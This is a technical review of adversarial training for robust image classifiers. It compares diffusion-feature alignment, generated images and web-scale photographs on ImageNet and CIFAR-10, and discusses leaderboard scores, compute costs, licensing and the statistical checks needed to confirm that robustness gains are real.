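
### Aligning the classifier with the diffusion model

A diffusion model computes internal features as it estimates the clean image, but ordinary sampling keeps only the finished image. Huang and colleagues also use the features, in a method they call diffusion representation alignment. They had noticed that the more robust CIFAR-10 classifiers on RobustBench tended to have features more like EDM's. The features resembled an ordinary classifier's less strongly, so higher clean accuracy alone probably doesn't explain the similarity to EDM. They therefore tested whether making a classifier's features more like a diffusion model's would make it more robust.

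On ImageNet, alignment adds four operations to training.

1. Add a little noise to the picture's latent code and run LightningDiT on it. On a scale from 0 for pure noise to 1 for the clean picture, the noise level is 0.8.
2. Take the features from layer 14 of LightningDiT's 28 layers, and set two of the 1,152 channels to zero.
3. Pass the classifier's own features through a small three-layer network, which converts them to the same form.
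4. Add a penalty to the training loss for any difference in direction between the two sets of features.

If h stands for the classifier's features, g for the small network and z for the diffusion model's features, the loss can be written as

$$L = L_{\text{TRADES}} + \lambda\left(1-\frac{g(h)\cdot z}{\|g(h)\|\,\|z\|}\right)$$

The fraction is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. It doesn't depend on their lengths, so the classifier only has to match the pattern of the features. Huang and colleagues chose λ = 1.2 from tests on CIFAR-100 and kept it for ImageNet, so tuning it on ImageNet might improve the result.

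The two channels set to zero had abnormally large values in almost every picture. If the other 1,150 channels had values around 1 and these two had values around 100, these two would account for about 95% of the vector's squared length. The classifier could then keep the penalty low by matching two numbers that contain little information about the picture.

Alignment increased training time by about 13% and memory use by about 3 GB. These increases are small because the diffusion network isn't being trained, and because computing its features takes one evaluation instead of the dozens or hundreds needed to generate an image. The finished classifier needs neither the diffusion model nor the small network, so alignment doesn't slow it down.

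With alignment, ConvNeXt-B's ℓ∞ accuracy rose a further 2.08 points to 56.42%, close to the 56.3% that Singh and colleagues reached using photographs alone. ViT-B/16's ℓ∞ accuracy rose 0.65 points to 55.53%, and its clean accuracy rose from 74.67% to 76.86%. Much of the 0.65-point gain could be due to the limited number of test images, but the improvement in clean accuracy is more convincing.

The next table gives Huang and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10, where the gain from alignment tended to shrink as the number of generated images grew.

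| Classifier | Generated images | Epochs | Robust accuracy | With alignment | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-10 | None | 200 | 55.25% | 57.29% | 2.04 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 1 million | 400 | 63.35% | 64.12% | 0.77 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 20 million | 2,400 | 67.31% | 67.83% | 0.52 |
| ViT-B/2 | 20 million | 500 | 66.47% | 67.74% | 1.27 |
| ViT-B/2 | 50 million | 2,000 | 71.31% | 71.77% | 0.46 |

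The classifier probably learns some of the same things from generated images and from alignment, so alignment is most useful when compute is limited. With 1 million images and 400 epochs, the aligned classifier scored slightly above the 63.96% that Wang and colleagues reached with an unaligned classifier, which they trained for twice as many epochs with a larger batch.

### Why the diffusion model's features help

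Huang and colleagues tried replacing the diffusion features with features from DINOv3, CLIP or MAE (a model that learns by filling in hidden parts of pictures) as the training target. None of them worked as a replacement, even though DINOv3's features are excellent for ordinary image classification, so good general-purpose features are evidently not enough.

They also tested whether noise explained the benefit. They trained an ordinary classifier on noisy CIFAR-10 images, using the same type of network as EDM's encoder. Its accuracy was similar to that of a simple classifier built on EDM's features, but aligning with the noise-trained classifier gave 62.62% robust accuracy, below the 63.35% without alignment. Since the type of network and the noise were the same, the benefit of aligning with EDM probably comes from its having learned to reconstruct the clean image.

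Aligning the classifier with the diffusion model made it less sensitive to small changes in the picture, especially broad, smooth ones, whereas aligning it with the noisy-picture classifier made it more sensitive to finer detail, where an attacker can easily hide changes.

These tests also suggest that external data was not the main reason for the gain. LightningDiT's encoder was aligned with DINOv2, so its features could have carried over what DINOv2 learned from web photographs. If that were the main reason, DINOv3 should have been a good target too. On CIFAR-10, aligning with EDM, which was trained only on CIFAR-10, gave 64.09% on average over repeated runs, while aligning with Stable Diffusion 1.5, which was trained on web images, gave 63.60%.

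Diffusion features are not very robust by themselves. Yagoda and colleagues reported 46.0% robust accuracy for a classifier built on a frozen diffusion model, but their method adds random noise at test time, which can hide weaknesses from an attacker. When Huang and colleagues averaged the attack over that noise, robust accuracy fell to 17.3%. Adversarially training the diffusion encoder itself worked better, reaching 55.76% on CIFAR-10 without generated images. Aligning a WideResNet instead gave 57.29% and took less time per epoch.

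Huang and colleagues also reduced the features of CIFAR-10 classifiers to their main directions of variation and counted how many directions were needed to recover 99% of the original clean accuracy. Classifiers trained with neither generated images nor alignment needed 14, compared with 11 for generated images alone, 42 for alignment alone and 15 for both. Generated images appear to concentrate the useful information in fewer directions, while alignment spreads it over more. Accuracy under attack peaked at 9 directions for classifiers trained with neither method, 11 with generated images, and 22 or 23 with alignment.

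Huang and colleagues suspect that the concentration occurs because generated images are easier to classify than real ones. They add that image quality may not be the main reason generated images help. Wang and colleagues instead emphasize quality and difficult examples, and nobody has yet tested the two explanations against each other on ImageNet.

Sparse autoencoders are trained to reconstruct a classifier's features from a few entries in a large learned dictionary. For ViT-B/16 on ImageNet, generated images and alignment both reduced the reconstruction error, which suggests that the classifier's features had become easier to separate. That fits a theory in which attacks exploit overlapping features, but it doesn't show that the separation caused the robustness.

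### How much credit belongs to DINOv3

In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) describe a training set far larger than ImageNet. They began with about 17 billion images from public Instagram posts and selected 1.689 billion that covered a balanced range of subjects. They added several public datasets, including ImageNet, and web images resembling those in chosen research datasets. The main network has 6.7 billion parameters, and the published ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-B are smaller networks trained to imitate it.

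DINOv3 also trained on ImageNet's photographs, without their labels. A tenth of its training batches contained only these photographs. With 1 million training steps and 4,096 images per batch, that is about 410 million images, so DINOv3 had trained on each photograph roughly 320 times before Huang and colleagues began their 100 epochs.

DINOv3 alone can't explain the gains of 4.94 and 3.26 points, because the classifiers with and without generated images started from the same weights. Generated images improved the classifier even though it had already benefited from over a billion photographs. A likely reason is that DINOv3's training involved no attacks, so the classifier had to learn robustness from the labelled images available during the final 100 epochs.

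The size of the gain may still depend on the initial weights. Huang and colleagues also trained ViT-B/16 from random weights, but only with generated images in the mixture, so there is no matching run without them for comparison.

| Starting weights | Real images | Real and generated | Real and generated, with alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | – | 48.06% | 50.24% |
| DINOv3 | 51.62% | 54.88% | 55.53% |

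Alignment added 2.18 points when training started from random weights and 0.65 when it started from DINOv3. Generated images might follow the same pattern and help more when the classifier has learned less beforehand. They might instead help less, because a transformer trained from random weights may still be underfitting the real photographs. The result could also differ for ConvNeXt-B, for which the table has no run from random weights.

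Singh and colleagues' ViT-S scored 31.8% from a random initialization, but this result can't fill the empty cell because the network was smaller and was trained for half as many epochs with a different loss. The gap between 31.8% and 48.06% is therefore very weak evidence about the effect of generated images.

With generated images in both runs, starting from DINOv3 instead of random weights raised ViT-B/16's robust accuracy by 6.82 points, about twice the gain from adding generated images to the DINOv3 start. Much of DINOv3's advantage may come from starting with useful features of any origin, rather than specifically from its web photographs. Singh and colleagues gained 7.3 points with ViT-S by starting from an ordinary classifier trained on ImageNet alone, and found no additional benefit from starting with one pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a much larger collection.

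Even the run from random weights depends indirectly on outside data, because LightningDiT's encoder was trained using DINOv2. In *Reconstruction vs. Generation*, Yao, Yang and Wang (2025) report that LightningDiT trained more than 21 times as fast as the original diffusion transformer, and they credit this encoder with part of the speedup.

The scores of 54.34% and 54.88% should be compared with results that use external data, while the differences from the baselines are reasonable evidence that generated images help. Training a ViT-B/16 from random weights on ImageNet's photographs alone would fill the empty cell and take about 133 GPU-hours for 100 epochs. Starting both runs from an ordinary ImageNet classifier would test whether the gain remains without DINOv3 and avoid the difficulties of training from random weights.

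## Scaling up with generated images or real web images

Two groups report ImageNet classifiers with more than 70% robust accuracy, one using generated images and the other using more than a billion photographs from the web. Their results are about 15 points above the best result Huang and colleagues obtained with 4 million generated images. A third approach improves training on ImageNet's own photographs without adding images.

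### The highest reported score

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, studied how the amount of generated data, classifier size and training strategy affect robustness on ImageNet. (They are not the Wu and colleagues who trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10.) In their abstract they report 71.54% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, and they credit both generated data and larger classifiers. They describe earlier improvements from generated images as limited, which fits the 0.86 points that Gowal and colleagues gained.

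The abstract leaves out ε, the generator, the number of images, the network and any pretraining. An ε below 4/255 would make the score easier to reach. Using a text-to-image generator or starting from DINOv3 would bring in web photographs indirectly. The abstract also doesn't separate the effect of more data from that of a larger network, so readers can't tell how much of the 71.54% is due to generated images.

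The 0.54-point lead over the web-image result of 71.0% is too small to mean much. Researchers usually run AutoAttack on 5,000 ImageNet test images. At that sample size, the lead amounts to 27 images, and a score near 71% has a standard error of about 0.6 points.

### Loss oscillation

When Wu, Huang and colleagues scaled up, the loss oscillated, which they report led to adversarial overfitting, another name for robust overfitting. They propose strategies to reduce it but don't describe them in the abstract. Half a million generated images were enough to prevent robust overfitting on CIFAR-10, but this protection may not carry over to ImageNet, possibly because larger networks fit their training images more closely.

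Some oscillation is normal in adversarial training because the attack changes whenever the weights do. An update that removes one weakness can create another, which the next attack exploits. Research on other datasets and shorter attacks describes two ways this can go wrong.

Robust overfitting sets in gradually. *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measures the difficulty of each training image by its average loss during training. Its theory and experiments both indicate that difficult images make the overfitting worse, and giving those images less influence reduced it. This could help with generated images that have the wrong label, since a Norfolk terrier labelled "Norwich terrier" would probably keep a high loss throughout training. But it could also reduce the influence of difficult images with correct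 labels, which may be some of the most useful ones.

Catastrophic overfitting is more sudden and occurs in training with very short attacks. The classifier learns to resist the short attack but not longer ones, and its accuracy under a longer attack can collapse within an epoch. In *Rethinking Fast Adversarial Training*, Zareapoor and Shamsolmoali (2025) found that abrupt, irregular swings in the loss accompany this collapse, which is most likely at large perturbation budgets. They stabilise training with Douglas–Rachford splitting, an optimisation method that divides a problem into two parts and alternates between them.

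When the loss oscillates, testing held-out photographs after every epoch, once with the training attack and once with 20 steps of PGD, can distinguish two possible explanations. If accuracy declines slowly under both attacks, the classifier is overfitting its training images. If accuracy stays high under the training attack but collapses under 20-step PGD, the training attack is too short. Recording the loss separately for real and generated images also helps, because a few bad classes in the generated set could cause swings that the average hides.

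### A cheap first stage and a costly second one

In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) scaled up with real photographs instead of generated images. They are not the group behind the CIFAR recipe. Their method, AdvXL, trains on most of its images at low resolution with a weak attack.

1. In the first stage, it shrinks the images to 112 pixels and uses a single attack step. A transformer with patches 16 pixels wide then handles 49 patches per image instead of 196. The shorter attack halves the compute again, so each image takes about an eighth as much as in the second stage.
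2. In the second stage, it returns to 224 pixels and three attack steps for 38.4 million samples, equal to 30 passes through ImageNet.

For their largest networks, Wang, Li and colleagues shrank the images further, to 84 pixels, and used two attack steps in the first stage. They also added a brief third stage at 336 pixels. The first stage covered 5.12 billion samples, and the later stages took less than a tenth of the compute.

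The second stage is short, but in tests with ViT-B/16 on ImageNet alone, it raised accuracy under 20-step PGD from 39.3% to 52.5%. Using three attack steps instead of one in the first stage made no difference to the final score. Keeping the images at full size throughout gave 54.5%, so shrinking them lost two points but cut the first stage's compute to a quarter. Dropping three-quarters of the patches instead, which saves as much compute, gave at most 49.3%.

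Generated images might suit this schedule well. If a classifier can train mostly on images 84 or 112 pixels wide, fine detail matters less, and the second stage could use only real photographs. A 64-pixel ImageNet generator, which is of little use for training at 224 pixels, would then be worth testing.

### Captions in place of class labels

Photographs from the web have captions but no class labels. AdvXL converts the captions into training targets with the text encoder of a CLIP model, which gives a picture and its caption similar vectors. The text encoder stays frozen, and only the image network learns. For a batch of n pictures with image vectors u and caption vectors t, the loss is

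$$L=-\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\log\frac{e^{\,t_i\cdot u_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\,t_i\cdot u_j/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{\,u_i\cdot t_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\,u_i\cdot t_j/\tau}}\right)$$

The first fraction is the probability of choosing the right picture for caption i, and the second is the probability of choosing the right caption for picture i. A smaller τ concentrates these probabilities on the best matches. The attack changes the pictures within ε to maximize the loss, so each picture matches its own caption less well and the other captions better. The same text encoder can also encode class names, and the resulting vectors serve as the weights of a classifier.

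The size of the text encoder hardly affected robust accuracy, which stayed between 62.2% and 62.3% when Wang, Li and colleagues tried three sizes with the same image network.

### What more photographs added

The largest network, ViT-g/14, has about a billion parameters and was trained on ImageNet and DataComp-1B, a set of about 1.3 billion captioned web images. It reached 83.9% clean accuracy and 71.0% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 4/255. Its robust accuracy is 11.4 points above the previous record of 59.6%, set by a Swin-L transformer that Liu, Dong and colleagues trained in 2023.

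That gain combines the effects of a larger network, more photographs and longer training. The next table partly separates these effects. It gives robust accuracy under 20 steps of PGD, an easier test than AutoAttack, and compute in units of 10¹⁹ operations, as Wang, Li and colleagues count them.

| Network | Photographs besides ImageNet | First-stage samples | Compute | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
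| ViT-B/16 | None | 256 million | 0.5 | 52.5% |
| ViT-L/16 | None | 256 million | 1.7 | 54.7% |
| ViT-H/14 | None | 256 million | 5.7 | 54.9% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K (13 million) | 256 million | 1.7 | 56.1% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K (13 million) | 789 million | 3.4 | 58.3% |
| ViT-H/14 | ImageNet-21K (13 million) | 789 million | 8.1 | 60.5% |
| ViT-L/16 | LAION-400M (400 million) | 2.56 billion | 8.8 | 62.2% |
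| ViT-H/14 | DataComp-1B (1.3 billion) | 5.12 billion | 38.6 | 68.2% |

The two ViT-L/16 runs with 256 million samples differ only in their data, so comparing them isolates the effect of variety. Adding ImageNet-21K, a larger collection with about 19,000 classes, cut the number of times the network was trained on each photograph from about 200 to 20 and raised robust accuracy by 1.4 points. Training longer on the combined data added another 2.2 points, while longer training on ImageNet alone brought diminishing gains.

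Larger networks also needed more data. Moving from ViT-L to ViT-H added 0.2 points with ImageNet alone and 2.2 points with ImageNet-21K. The same may be true of generated images, in which case tests with small classifiers would underestimate the value of a large generated set.

Huang and colleagues gained three to five points from 4 million generated images, while roughly 12 million real photographs from ImageNet-21K added 1.4 points here. This doesn't prove that generated images are better, because most of the photographs show classes outside the test, while every generated image was meant to show one of the thousand classes in it. Huang and colleagues also used smaller networks, started from DINOv3 and tested with AutoAttack.

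The bottom two rows of the table differ in network, dataset and number of samples, so the six-point gap between them can't be attributed to any one of these differences.

### Better training on ImageNet alone

Singh and colleagues' recipe, which uses only ImageNet's photographs, also works for larger networks. Their ConvNeXt-L, a larger version of the network that scored 56.3%, scored 57.7% after 128 million samples. Training it took about a third of the compute used for the record Swin-L, and it scored about two points lower.

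Testing the same ConvNeXt-L on images 320 pixels wide instead of 224 raised its score to 59.4%, almost equal to the Swin-L's. Its score under ℓ2 attacks rose from 47.0% to 56.2%, partly because an image's ℓ2 norm grows with its width while the attacker's limit stays at 2. Larger images don't constrain an ℓ∞ attacker in this way, because its limit applies to each pixel separately.

Part of AdvXL's lead may also come from higher image resolution, though the lead is too large for resolution to explain most of it. ViT-H/14 scored 68.2% under PGD before its training stage at 336 pixels, and 69.8% afterwards under AutoAttack, which is a harder test. The previous ℓ∞ record came from a classifier trained at 224 pixels, so a fair comparison would test both at the same resolution.

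ViT-g/14 was also more robust to attacks it hadn't been trained against. It scored 70.4% under ℓ2 attacks, 14.2 points above the best earlier classifier trained against ℓ∞. Under ℓ1 attacks, which limit the sum of all the pixel changes, it scored 46.7%, a gain of 12.9 points.

### Where the results stand on the leaderboard

As of May 2026, RobustBench's table of downloadable ImageNet models included neither of the scores above 70%. A Swin-L trained with the MIMIR method led with 59.68%, followed by the Swin-L of Liu, Dong and colleagues with 59.56%. Singh and colleagues' ConvNeXt-L was seventh with 57.70%, and their ConvNeXt-B was ninth with 56.14%. The full leaderboard on the website lists a few more models.

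The best published scores are therefore about 12 points higher than the top of the table. Researchers normally add a model by submitting it, so a missing model hasn't necessarily failed a check. The results of Huang and colleagues are also missing from the table. Their best ConvNeXt-B, with generated images and alignment, would rank eighth with 56.42%.

Of the two high scores, AdvXL's is easier to verify. Its code repository, UCSC-VLAA's *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024), provides the ViT-H/14 and ViT-g/14 weights and a script that runs AutoAttack on them.

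### The same network with different data

The next table compares the best available scores for each network. The generated-image column gives Huang and colleagues' results without alignment. Scores marked "PGD" come from the 20-step test and would be lower under AutoAttack.

| Network | Parameters | ImageNet photographs alone | With generated images | With web photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
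| ViT-B/16 | 87 million | 54.7% | 54.9% | – |
| ConvNeXt-B | 89 million | 56.3% | 54.3% | – |
| ConvNeXt-L | 198 million | 58.5% | – | 58.5% (PGD) |
| ViT-L/16 | 304 million | 54.7% (PGD) | – | 62.2% (PGD) |
| ViT-g/14 | 1,013 million | – | – | 71.0% |

Singh and colleagues trained the two base-sized networks for more than twice as many epochs as Huang and colleagues did and changed their first layer, so those rows don't show that generated images are useless.

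The ConvNeXt-L row shows, more surprisingly, that a larger collection of photographs doesn't guarantee a more robust classifier. Wang, Li and colleagues trained this network on 400 million web photographs with their two-stage method and got 58.5% under PGD. Liu, Dong and colleagues got 58.5% under the harder AutoAttack with ImageNet alone. Web photographs helped ViT-L/16 far more, by 7.5 points, although that run also covered about ten times as many samples. Shrinking the images may also suit transformers better than convolutional networks.

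The 71.54% result has no place in the table because the abstract doesn't identify the network.

### Compute, licences and privacy

One unit of compute in AdvXL's figures is roughly 170 GPU-hours on H100s. This estimate comes from Huang and colleagues' 100-epoch run, which takes about 133 GPU-hours, and a ConvNeXt-B run of the same length, which comes to 0.8 AdvXL units.

| Approach | Images | Training, in H100-hours | Making the images, in H100-hours |
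|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues, ConvNeXt-B | 1.28 million photographs | 330 | 0 |
| Huang and colleagues, ViT-B/16 or ConvNeXt-B | The same, plus 4 million generated | 133 | 110 to 1,100 |
| AdvXL, ViT-g/14 | The same, plus 1.3 billion from the web | 10,500 | 0 |

These figures exclude pretraining, and the one for AdvXL may be much too low. It is 10,500 hours, or about 440 days, while Wang, Li and colleagues mention thousands of TPU- or GPU-days for training at this scale. The table also excludes downloading, filtering and storing a billion photographs. Generating a set as large as DataComp-1B with LightningDiT would still take roughly 36,000 to 360,000 GPU-hours, which is more compute than training on it would take.

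Web photographs carry more legal and privacy risk than generated images. DataComp-1B comes from Common Crawl, an archive of public web pages, and many of the people who took or appear in such photographs never agreed to this use. The AdvXL repository has an Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use, but the repository's owners can't license other people's photographs. Collections can also be withdrawn, as 80 Million Tiny Images was.

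RobustBench requires users to download ImageNet themselves because of the dataset's licensing, and points them to a sign-up page for people with an academic email address. Generated images reduce some of these problems because a laboratory can share them without sharing the photographs, but a generator can still copy its training images.

### Choosing between them

The released AdvXL weights are the best starting point for someone who needs the most robust ImageNet classifier and can run a billion-parameter model. Using them requires no training, and the smaller ViT-H/14 scores only 1.2 points lower.

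Singh and colleagues' recipe is the sensible starting point for a network of about 90 million parameters because it needs no new images. Generated images are worth adding if the classifier then overfits, or if more varied data is still raising robust accuracy when training ends. A first test with 4 million images takes less compute than most alternatives.

Collecting web photographs makes sense for an organisation with a large training budget, a large transformer and permission to use the images. Generated images have a clearer advantage where the web has few suitable pictures, as with medical scans or photographs from inside a factory. The generator would then have to learn from a small private collection, and the 1.84-point gain on TinyImageNet suggests that it may not learn enough.

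None of the published results described here compares generated and web images using the same network and training schedule. One feasible test would be to train ViT-L/16 three times with AdvXL's two stages, using 789 million first-stage samples each time. The first run would use only ImageNet's photographs. The second would add 12 million web photographs of the same thousand classes, and the third would instead add 12 million images from a generator trained only on ImageNet. All three runs would use the same second stage on ImageNet and the same AutoAttack test. Training would take about 1,700 H100-hours in total, and generating the images would take another 330 to 3,300.

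If the second and third runs scored about the same, the next step would be to enlarge both sets. Fan and colleagues found that, in ordinary training, the benefit of more generated images began to level off after about 4 million, so a tie at 12 million images might not last at 100 million.

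## Checking that the gain is real

A classifier trained with generated images can beat its baseline even if those images did not make it a better classifier. It may have trained for longer, or the test images may have suited it by chance. The generator may also have reproduced some of the test images. The baseline is the first thing to check, because the other tests mean little if the comparison is unfair.

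### A matched baseline

The baseline should train on real images alone, with the same network, initial weights, loss, augmentation, input size, number of weight updates and number of attack steps. Otherwise, a gain caused by another difference could be credited to the generated images.

The number of updates is easy to get wrong, because papers usually give training length in epochs. Suppose two ImageNet runs each last 100 epochs with batches of 1,024 images. A run with 1.28 million images per epoch makes 125,000 updates, but one whose epochs also include 4 million generated images makes about 516,000. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* doesn't define an epoch for its ImageNet runs, so readers would need a count of updates to know how long the runs were.

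Training both models for the same length of time can also be unfair to the generated images. *Efficient Semi-Supervised Adversarial Training via Latent Clustering-Based Data Reduction* (Ghosh, Xu and Zhang, 2025) states that adversarial training with extra images usually needs two to four times as many epochs to reach its best result. A short run may therefore stop too early for the model trained on both real and generated images, while a long run gives the baseline time to overfit. It is better to train each model for several different lengths and compare their best results.

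In Wang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 runs, 1 million generated images added 9.0 points between the best checkpoints and 18.2 between the last ones. The second figure is twice as large only because the baseline had overfitted by the end of training. The best checkpoint should be the one that scores highest on photographs held out from the training set.

The mixture and the baseline should also get the same amount of tuning. Suppose a group tries ten equally good settings for the mixture, and each measured score has a random error of about 0.5 points. The highest of the ten scores will be about 0.8 points too high on average, whereas the score of a baseline tried only once has no such upward bias.

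A matched baseline shows whether the generated images helped one particular training recipe. To show that the images are worth generating, a paper also needs to compare its result with the strongest recipe that uses only photographs, such as that of Singh and colleagues.

### AutoAttack and the number of test images

Testing with AutoAttack reduces the risk that a weak attack makes a classifier look more robust than it is, but the score is hard to interpret unless the norm and ε are reported with it. For example, Huang and colleagues' ConvNeXt-B, trained with generated images, scored 54.34% at 4/255 and 65.26% at 2/255. One of AutoAttack's four attacks, Square, doesn't use gradients. If Square fools the classifier on many images where the gradient attacks failed, the gradients are probably misleading, and the classifier needs to be tested with an attack designed for it.

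The usual 5,000 test images are a tenth of ImageNet's validation set, and a different 5,000 would give a slightly different score. For an accuracy p measured on n images, the 95% interval is roughly

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At 55% accuracy, the 95% confidence interval is ±1.4 points with 5,000 test images and ±0.4 points with 50,000. The interval for the difference between two classifiers, each tested on its own sample, is √2 times as wide, or about ±2.0 and ±0.6 points.

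Huang and colleagues don't state how many test images they used. Even if they used only 5,000, their gains of 4.94 and 3.26 points from generated images would be well outside the ±2.0-point margin of error.

They do give the standard deviation over three training runs, but it leaves out the error from testing on a limited sample of images. The runs differ in the random choices made during training, such as the order of the images, and normally share the same test images. If those test images happen to be easy, all the runs score too high and the spread stays small. For ViT-B/16 trained on photographs alone, the standard deviation was 0.02 points, or one image in 5,000, while the standard error from sampling 5,000 images would be 0.7 points.

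Three runs are also too few to measure the spread well. If run scores follow a normal distribution, the true standard deviation could plausibly be from half to six times the measured value.

Testing both classifiers on the same images gives a tighter comparison. Images that both get right, or both get wrong, don't affect the difference. If b is the share that only the new classifier gets right and c the share that only the baseline gets right, the gain and its 95% interval are

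$$(b-c)\;\pm\;1.96\sqrt{\frac{b+c-(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Suppose that, out of 5,000 test images, the new classifier alone gets 400 right and the baseline alone gets 250 right. The gain is 3 points, and pairing the results by image narrows its interval from ±2.0 to ±1.0. Getting the same interval without pairing would take four times as many test images. Pairing requires the result for each image, so a paper should publish those results along with the averages.

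A small gain needs to be larger than both the sampling error of the test set and the variation between training runs. Gowal and colleagues tested on the full ImageNet test set, where training with generated images raised robust accuracy from 44.44% to 45.30%. This gain of 0.86 points, or 430 images, is larger than the unpaired interval of ±0.6 points. But it comes from comparing one trained classifier with another, and their ten CIFAR-10 runs varied by 0.39 points. If that figure is a standard deviation and ImageNet runs vary as much, two identical set-ups would differ by 0.86 points or more about one time in eight. The gain is therefore probably real, and a few more runs would reduce the uncertainty more than a larger test set would.

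Xie et al. (2025), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation with Stronger Individual Attacks*, attacked robust ImageNet classifiers on a million images from CC3M, a collection of captioned web images. With that many images, the sampling error is only about ±0.1 points. They report a gap between small-scale and million-scale results, but some of it may come from using a different kind of image.

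### Generated images that resemble test images

A classifier may do well on a test image because it trained on a very similar one. In *Rethinking RobustBench*, Pan, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that this inflates the scores of classifiers trained on very large generated sets. They measured how similar images are in feature space, where distance reflects content more than individual pixels.

- Generated images were more similar to the test images than the original training images were.
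- The test images that benefited most from the generated images were the ones most similar to them.
- Training on a small fraction of the generated images, such as the 1% most similar to the test set, could give about the same robustness as training on all of them.

They don't name the datasets or the exact similarity measure in their abstract. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are the most likely datasets, since most RobustBench records that use generated data are on those two. None of the ImageNet papers discussed here repeats the analysis.

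A good generator should produce images like the test images, because both should follow the same distribution. A larger set will also contain closer matches by chance. If images vary along k independent directions in feature space, the distance to the nearest of n random images shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−1/k). With k = 20, the nearest match in a set 1,000 times larger than the training set would be about 29% closer, even if the generator had no access to the test images. Pan and colleagues attribute the similarity to random generation on a large scale, so they and their critics would disagree mainly about whether the similarity is an unfair advantage.

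The 1% result is also hard to interpret. Selecting those images required the test set, which training on the full generated set does not use. A small share of a very large set can also give most of the gain without such selection. In Wang and colleagues' 400-epoch CIFAR-10 runs, 500,000 generated images, or 1% of the largest set, gave over four-fifths of the gain from that full set.

If the full set had only 1 million images, however, 1% of it would be 10,000 images. Wang and colleagues gained just 1.34 points from 50,000, so matching the full set's results with 10,000 would be strong evidence that similarity to the test images matters.

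Two other experiments selected useful images without measuring their similarity to test images. Ghosh and colleagues grouped images by a classifier's internal features and favoured those near the boundary between classes, but kept some from elsewhere. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, 10% of the generated images gave about the same robustness as all of them. *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* (2021) used a network that separates real images from generated ones to rank 6 million generated images by realism, split the ranking into ten equal groups, and trained a classifier on each group together with CIFAR-10's training images. Robust accuracy differed by up to 4 points between the most and least realistic groups. Realistic images can therefore help more than unrealistic ones without being copies of particular test images.

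Results on other test sets are also evidence against the CIFAR-10 gain being greatly inflated. *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested 706 robust classifiers under changes in the images or the attack. For CIFAR-10, the changed images were either taken from four other photograph collections or altered by one of 15 kinds of corruption, such as fog and noise. The table compares two WideResNet-70-16 classifiers from these results.

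| Extra training images | Standard test set | Changed images, same attack | Standard images, new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 66.79% | 42.60% | 33.65% |
| Generated, DDPM | 66.24% | 42.76% | 33.65% |

The second classifier's accuracy fell slightly less than the first's on the changed images. It should have fallen more if similarity to the standard test images had inflated its score. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the corrupted images are altered copies of the standard test images. The extra real photographs may also include close matches to test images, because they come from the same web collection as CIFAR-10.

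Leakage would make the generated images closer to the test images than to other photographs that the generator never trained on. A direct test has three steps.

1. Remove duplicates from the training set and set aside 50 photographs per class. On ImageNet that is 50,000, or about 4% of the training set. Train the generator and the classifiers without them.
2. For each test image and each photograph set aside, measure the distance to the nearest generated image in the same feature space. Without leakage, the two sets of distances should be similar.
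3. Measure how much the generated images raise robust accuracy on each set. If the gains match, the classifier has learned something that carries over to new photographs. A clearly larger gain on the test images suggests leakage.

Setting photographs aside requires training a new generator without them. With a released generator such as LightningDiT, researchers can use ImageNet-V2's newer photographs instead. These photographs differ somewhat from ImageNet's, so researchers should compare the gains rather than the scores.

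The most direct form of leakage is training the generator on the test images, as may have happened with TinyImageNet. Text-to-image models carry a similar risk on ImageNet, because its test photographs came from the web.

### Other attacks and other images

A gain against the training attack may not carry over to other attacks, so it is useful to also test with ℓ2 attacks, a larger ε and attacks on corrupted images. Li and colleagues found that robust accuracy on the standard CIFAR-10 test usually predicted the other results well. They fitted a straight line for each type of change, and its slope gives the gain to expect under that change for each point gained on the standard test.

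| Type of change | Slope | Expected from a 5-point gain |
|---|---|---|
| Other photograph collections | 0.64 | 3.2 points |
| Corrupted images | 0.79 | 4.0 points |
| Larger ε or a different norm | 0.66 | 3.3 points |
| Other attacks, such as changing colours or warping the image | 0.37 | 1.9 points |

The last line fits much worse than the others. All four lines come from CIFAR-10, so they are only a rough guide for ImageNet. ConvNeXt-B's ℓ2 gain of 3.53 points is about what the third slope predicts from its ℓ∞ gain, but ViT-B/16's ℓ2 accuracy fell.

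Some methods do far worse than the lines predict. One CIFAR-10 classifier lost 46 points of robust accuracy when Li and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the images, compared with an average loss of 9. It ranked 22nd on the standard test but 57th on the changed images and attacks combined.

For ImageNet, robust accuracy was 27 points lower on average on changed images and 22 points lower under new attacks. Li and colleagues extrapolated from the fitted lines and predicted that existing training methods could reach at most 43% on the changed images. They made this prediction in 2023, before the ImageNet scores above 70% were reported, so the classifiers with those scores would be worth testing in the same way.

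### Accuracy by class

An average over 1,000 classes can hide serious losses in some of them. If robust accuracy rises by 4 points in 900 classes and falls by 10 in the other 100, the average still rises by 2.6 points. Training on generated images could easily have this effect, since generators produce poor images of some classes. Huang and colleagues report only averages for ImageNet.

Changes in single classes are hard to measure because the full test set has only 50 images of each class, and a 5,000-image sample has about five. Suppose that in every class the new classifier corrects the baseline's errors on 8% of the images and makes new errors on 5%, for a true gain of 3 points. With 50 images per class, about a fifth of the classes would still appear to get worse by chance, so the number of classes that appear to decline is weak evidence of real declines.

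Pooling related classes makes the estimate of a gain more precise. Twenty terrier breeds together have 1,000 test images, enough to measure a gain to within about ±2.2 points. Researchers should choose the groups before seeing the results, for instance by picking the classes whose generated images a separate classifier often fails to recognise.

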